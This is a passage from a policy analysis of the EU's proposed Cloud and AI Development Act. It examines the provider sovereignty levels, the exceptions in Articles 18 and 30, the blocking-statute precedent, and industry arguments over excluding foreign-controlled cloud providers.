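The draft's list of audit evidence is also inconsistent with its criteria. The list includes a Commission decision approving the owner's country, which the criteria require only at Level 3. This looks like a drafting error, since the list is only indicative, but if auditors insisted on the decision at Level 2, every provider under American control would fail unless the Commission had approved the United States.

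Licensed operators are better placed, though S3NS is harder to classify than Bleu because Google both supplies its software and holds a minority stake in it. Under the annexes, auditors should look beyond share ownership to very long supply contracts that come with structural links and give similar control. An auditor would have to decide whether Google's stake and supply role give it that kind of control.

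### Can a European firm with American business reach Level 3?

SAP or OVHcloud could probably qualify for Level 3, which depends on who controls the provider. Having American customers would not be enough to disqualify them. An auditor would trace every direct and indirect shareholder and get details of those with 5% or more, but the draft sets no fixed ownership ceiling like SecNumCloud's 39%.

From Level 2 up, the draft requires a European provider to keep its foreign subsidiaries legally, technically and operationally separate. An American subsidiary could have no administrator accounts on the European system and no authority to instruct the staff who run it, and it would have to pass any foreign government's request to the company in Europe.

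These rules would have helped OVHcloud in Ontario, where the judge relied partly on the Canadian subsidiary's past help in getting data from abroad. But the court also addressed its order to the French parent, and a rule that sends requests to the parent does not protect a parent that has already received one. Only foreign-controlled providers must be unable to comply with foreign orders. A European group that earned a third of its revenue in the United States would not have to prove that it could refuse an American order, although it might have more to lose by refusing than a smaller American-owned company.

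Propp thinks European companies with American business might breach the requirements. Under the current wording, they are more likely to pass while remaining exposed. Legislators could fix this by extending the duty to every provider at Level 3, but some of Europe's largest technology companies might then struggle to qualify.

### The exceptions in Articles 18 and 30

Article 18 lets the Commission approve a foreign country so that companies under its control can apply for Level 3. The country must have an adequacy decision, and its laws must not conflict with the limits on government access in Article 32 of the Data Act. It must not be able to make a provider interrupt its service or follow sanctions that EU or member state law doesn't recognise. It must have no measures that block state-of-the-art technology, keep its cloud market open to EU companies, and give them equal access to public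 contracts.

ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, says this route opens country by country, so a company cannot qualify on its own. The United States has the adequacy decision but would fail on sanctions, and the June order against Anthropic's models would probably count against it on technology. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen was more cautious when she presented the proposal, telling reporters that Level 3 was "currently very difficult" for American companies because of the CLOUD Act.

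Few other countries would pass easily if the Commission read the conditions literally. Britain and Canada, for example, have adequacy decisions but impose their own sanctions. Many of those sanctions match the EU's, so the condition on sanctions probably leaves room for judgment. Countries with close ties to the EU might qualify as much through political negotiation as through a legal test.

Article 30 lets a public buyer ignore the levels in exceptional cases. The buyer must show that no recognised service or reasonable alternative exists, that a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or that compliance would cost disproportionately more. A buyer can't create the first situation by writing requirements so narrow that only one company fits. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the Belgian law firm Eubelius expects competitors to bring legal challenges over the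 choices the law leaves to buyers. These would probably be the main check on abuse, since the article gives the Commission no power to approve each exception beforehand.

### Why the blocking statute has done little

The EU has tried before to stop companies obeying foreign law. It adopted its blocking statute in 1996, in response to American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute bans companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars the enforcement of judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover losses.

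A German case shows why the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, has had little effect. In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland, part of Deutsche Telekom, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, days after the United States put the bank on its sanctions list. Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and in December 2021 the Court of Justice held that a company could end such a contract without giving a reason, but that if the evidence suggested it was obeying American sanctions, it would have to prove otherwise. The Court added that judges must weigh the company's likely losses in the United States before forcing it to continue the contract.

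The ruling gave customers a real argument but changed companies' incentives little. A company that defies American sanctions risks heavy fines and the loss of dollar payments, while member states set the penalties for breaking the blocking statute and have seldom imposed any. A company can also often cite a commercial reason for leaving. When the United States sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, the statute's list contained only American measures on Cuba and Iran, so a European supplier that dropped the officials would not have broken the statute.

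The proposed act would instead exclude providers that could not resist foreign orders from public contracts before anything went wrong. Providers that broke the rules after recognition could face penalties and claims for compensation. This should influence companies that earn a lot from European governments. It would have less effect on a group that earned many times more in America, which is a reason to check ownership and business ties before signing a contract.

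### Exclusion or reserved demand

An association of large American technology companies called the proposal a "progressive market shutdown", according to FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026). Industry groups from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have also asked EU governments to revise it, Propp reports. American companies can point out that the US government's FedRAMP scheme also has tiers, but foreign companies can reach the highest one.

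The charge is exaggerated for now, because the Commission expects American companies' existing services to meet most Level 1 requirements, and Level 1 covers most public-sector uses. The charge is fair at Levels 3 and 4, where a company with excellent security could fail because of its owners. The Commission would reply that good security does not help if a court or president can give the owner an order.

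ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, argues that the most important cloud and AI services cannot realistically be fully insulated from the outside world, and that the rules would push more work into the top levels than the Commission expects. The Commission conceded much of the first point when it found SEAL-4 unattainable and excluded hardware from the new levels. The text of the rules also lends support to the second point, because the Commission could raise a level that a country had chosen and could extend assessments to private companies in critical sectors.

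European providers want some demand reserved for them because cloud services need enormous investment before they become cheap. Propp writes that OVHcloud estimates it needs 15% of the continent's public-sector procurement reserved to reach a competitive size. Levels 3 and 4 together would cover about 10% of uses, so the act might not reserve that much. Eurosmart (2026), which represents digital security companies, wants to close Level 3 to all foreign-controlled providers and remove the option of letting customers' data leave the EU at Levels 2 and 3.

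Closing Level 3 would strengthen protection against orders to a parent company. The separate case for reserving contracts to build up an industry depends on whether the protected companies improve. A ministry could pay more for a weaker service while those companies catch up.

France's national health data platform, the Health Data Hub, offers some evidence for both sides. In December 2023 the French data protection authority let the platform host a research database for the European Medicines Agency on Microsoft's cloud for three years, because it found that no provider shielded from foreign law could yet meet the platform's needs. Propp cites this finding as a sign of how buyers could use Article 30 to stay with American companies. But the platform chose Scaleway less than two and a half years later.

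American providers can argue that an earlier ban would have delayed medical research. European providers can answer that a large customer's commitment to leave gave them a reason to develop what was missing. Both arguments are plausible, but one case isn't enough to tell how much the commitment contributed. Article 30 doesn't limit how long a contract may run when a buyer has found no alternative, so a decision like the French one could tie a ministry to a foreign provider for years after a local company had become good enough.
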